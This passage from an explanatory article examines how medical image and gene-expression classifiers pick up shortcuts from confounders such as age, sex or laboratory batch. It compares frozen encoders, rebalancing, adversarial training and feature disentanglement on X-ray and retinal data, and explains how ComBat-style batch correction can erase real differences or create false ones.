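A frozen encoder helps because training on the skewed data cannot give it new ways to detect age. It keeps features that were useful for recognising pneumonia, such as signs of fluid in the lungs, and some of these also indicate heart failure. When the researchers unfroze more of the network, performance generally fell. Training on both diseases at once was worse for five of eight attributes, presumably because the network could still learn the shortcut for heart failure.

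Freezing accounted for only part of the improvement. When the data were skewed by sex, nearly all of the gain came from the earlier X-ray training. The predictions still tracked age and sex, so the method weakened the shortcut but did not remove it. With 111 test patients, the confidence intervals extend about 0.1 either side, so the smaller differences in the table are uncertain.

The method also works better when the confounder is hard to detect and the borrowed task isn't strongly associated with it. In another experiment, the researchers blurred the X-rays slightly differently depending on the diagnosis. When the difference was hard to detect, the method raised the AUC from 0.62 to 0.82, as high as with training on unskewed data. When it was easy to detect, the AUC rose only from 0.53 to 0.69. If the blur was also strongly associated with pneumonia, most of the benefit disappeared for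 all but the least detectable blur.

### Comparing the remedies

*Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* compares several remedies on the same data. One task was to detect fluid around the lungs in CheXpert X-rays, with sex as the confounder. Another was to detect drusen (deposits under the retina) in eye scans, with an artificially added noise pattern as the confounder. The confounder matched the label in 95 per cent of the training images.

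Besides rebalancing and adversarial training, the researchers tested disentanglement, which splits a network's internal features into one part for the disease and another for the confounder. A penalty discourages the parts from sharing information. They measured the overlap in three ways: distance correlation, mutual information and maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). The last column shows how accurately the disease part of the CheXpert network revealed a patient's sex, where 50 per cent is chance. (Adversarial training has only one part.)

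| Method | X-rays, balanced | X-rays, inverted | Eye scans, balanced | Eye scans, inverted | Sex revealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.79 | 0.46 | 0.92 | 0.74 | 85% |
| Rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 67% |
| Adversarial | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 69% |
| Adversarial + rebalancing | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 61% |
| Distance correlation | 0.79 | 0.49 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 76% |
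| Distance correlation + rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 54% |
| Mutual information | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 52% |
| Mutual information + rebalancing | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 50% |
| MMD | 0.74 | 0.49 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 82% |
| MMD + rebalancing | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 60% |

On the X-rays, adding distance correlation to rebalancing raised the inverted AUC from 0.84 to 0.85, far less than the variation between training runs. On the eye scans, it raised the AUC from 0.90 to 0.98 and made the results much more consistent. The combination also hid sex more thoroughly than rebalancing alone, but that matters only if the classifier would otherwise have used it.

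Distance correlation did little for the X-rays without rebalancing. Mutual information worked well without it but took 52 minutes to train on them, compared with 3 minutes for distance correlation with rebalancing. MMD may have done poorly because it compares the overall distributions of the two parts, so two identical copies would satisfy it despite sharing all their information.

The benefits depended on how strong the association was. On the inverted test of the X-rays, several methods already helped when 70 to 85 per cent of the training images followed the pattern. On the eye scans, they helped only when about 90 per cent or more did, but at 98 per cent they raised the AUC by as much as 0.4 to 0.5. Adversarial training without rebalancing got worse on the X-rays above 90 per cent, as expected if it erases the intended signal along with the confounder. All the methods dealt with one known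 confounder that the researchers had recorded for every training image.

### How batch correction erases or invents differences

Batch correction can go wrong in two opposite ways, depending on whether it uses the diagnoses. The simplest method ignores them and subtracts each batch's average. If a batch contains mostly cases, its average includes part of the disease's effect, so subtracting it removes some of the signal the classifier is meant to use.

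To avoid this, ComBat and similar programs can estimate the batch and disease effects together and subtract only the batch effect. Nygaard, Rødland and Hovig (2015), in *Methods that remove batch effects while retaining group differences*, showed that this can make chance differences look real. The program estimates the batch effect by comparing people with the same diagnosis across batches, and in a skewed design one of the batches has few people with a given diagnosis. Any error in the estimate shifts everyone in a batch together. Since most of them share a diagnosis, the shift looks like an effect of the disease.

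The amount of real information depends on comparisons within batches. A batch with *a* cases and *b* controls contributes 1/(1/*a* + 1/*b*), which is zero if either group is missing. For two equal batches, where a share *p* of the first are cases and the same share of the second are controls, the effective sample size is 4*p*(1 − *p*) times the actual one. The table applies this to a large study. The third column shows how much of a real difference between cases and controls survives if the laboratory subtracts batch averages. The last column shows how often a gene with no real difference would pass a 5 per cent significance test after a correction that preserves the diagnoses.

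| Cases in batch 1 | Effective sample size | Real difference left | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 100% | 5% |
| 75% | 75% | 75% | 9% |
| 90% | 36% | 36% | 24% |
| 99% | 4% | 4% | 70% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% | cannot be estimated |

Collecting more samples in the same proportions does not lower the false positive rate. Nygaard and colleagues confirmed this by running ComBat on random numbers, with 12, 120 and 1,200 samples split 1:5 and 5:1 between two batches. Small p-values remained too common at every sample size.

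They also reanalysed a study of two versions of a multiple sclerosis drug, in which several batches contained only one version. With ComBat, 2,011 genes appeared to respond differently to the two versions. When they included batch in the statistical test instead of correcting the data first, only 11 did.

The study's researchers accepted the general warning but disputed that figure. Nygaard and colleagues had averaged the two measurements taken from each sample. Towfic, Kusko and Zeskind (2016), in *Letter to the Editor response*, kept them separate, modelled the link between them, and found 1,474 differences even with batch included in the test. The true number is unclear. But measuring the same sample twice adds no new samples, so averaging should lose little information about the drugs. Such a large jump is therefore a reason to doubt the higher figure.

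*Overcoming the impacts of two-step batch effect correction on gene expression estimation* calls including batch in the analysis a one-step method. This suits a study that compares groups, but it is less useful for a diagnostic classifier, because a new patient's sample will usually come from a batch that was not in the training data. For classifiers, a correction that uses the diagnoses also causes leakage if a laboratory corrects the whole dataset before splitting it, because the test samples' labels have then influenced their features.

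Correction is still worthwhile when the imbalance is mild. In the simulations by Soneson and colleagues where some genes truly differed between the groups, ComBat lowered the classifiers' error rate at low levels of confounding and led them to select more of those genes.

A lower score after correction is hard to interpret, because the classifier may have lost the shortcut, the intended signal or some of both. Removing sex from the clinic's classifier should lower its accuracy on the clinic's own data from 90 to 80 per cent even if the correction works perfectly. In *Tumour-educated platelets for breast cancer detection*, correcting for hospital had reduced the classifiers' performance, but on the new samples from a single centre, training on corrected data raised one classifier's AUC from 0.54 to about 0.63. The sample was small enough that this difference could be chance, and an AUC of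 0.63 is still too low for a useful test.
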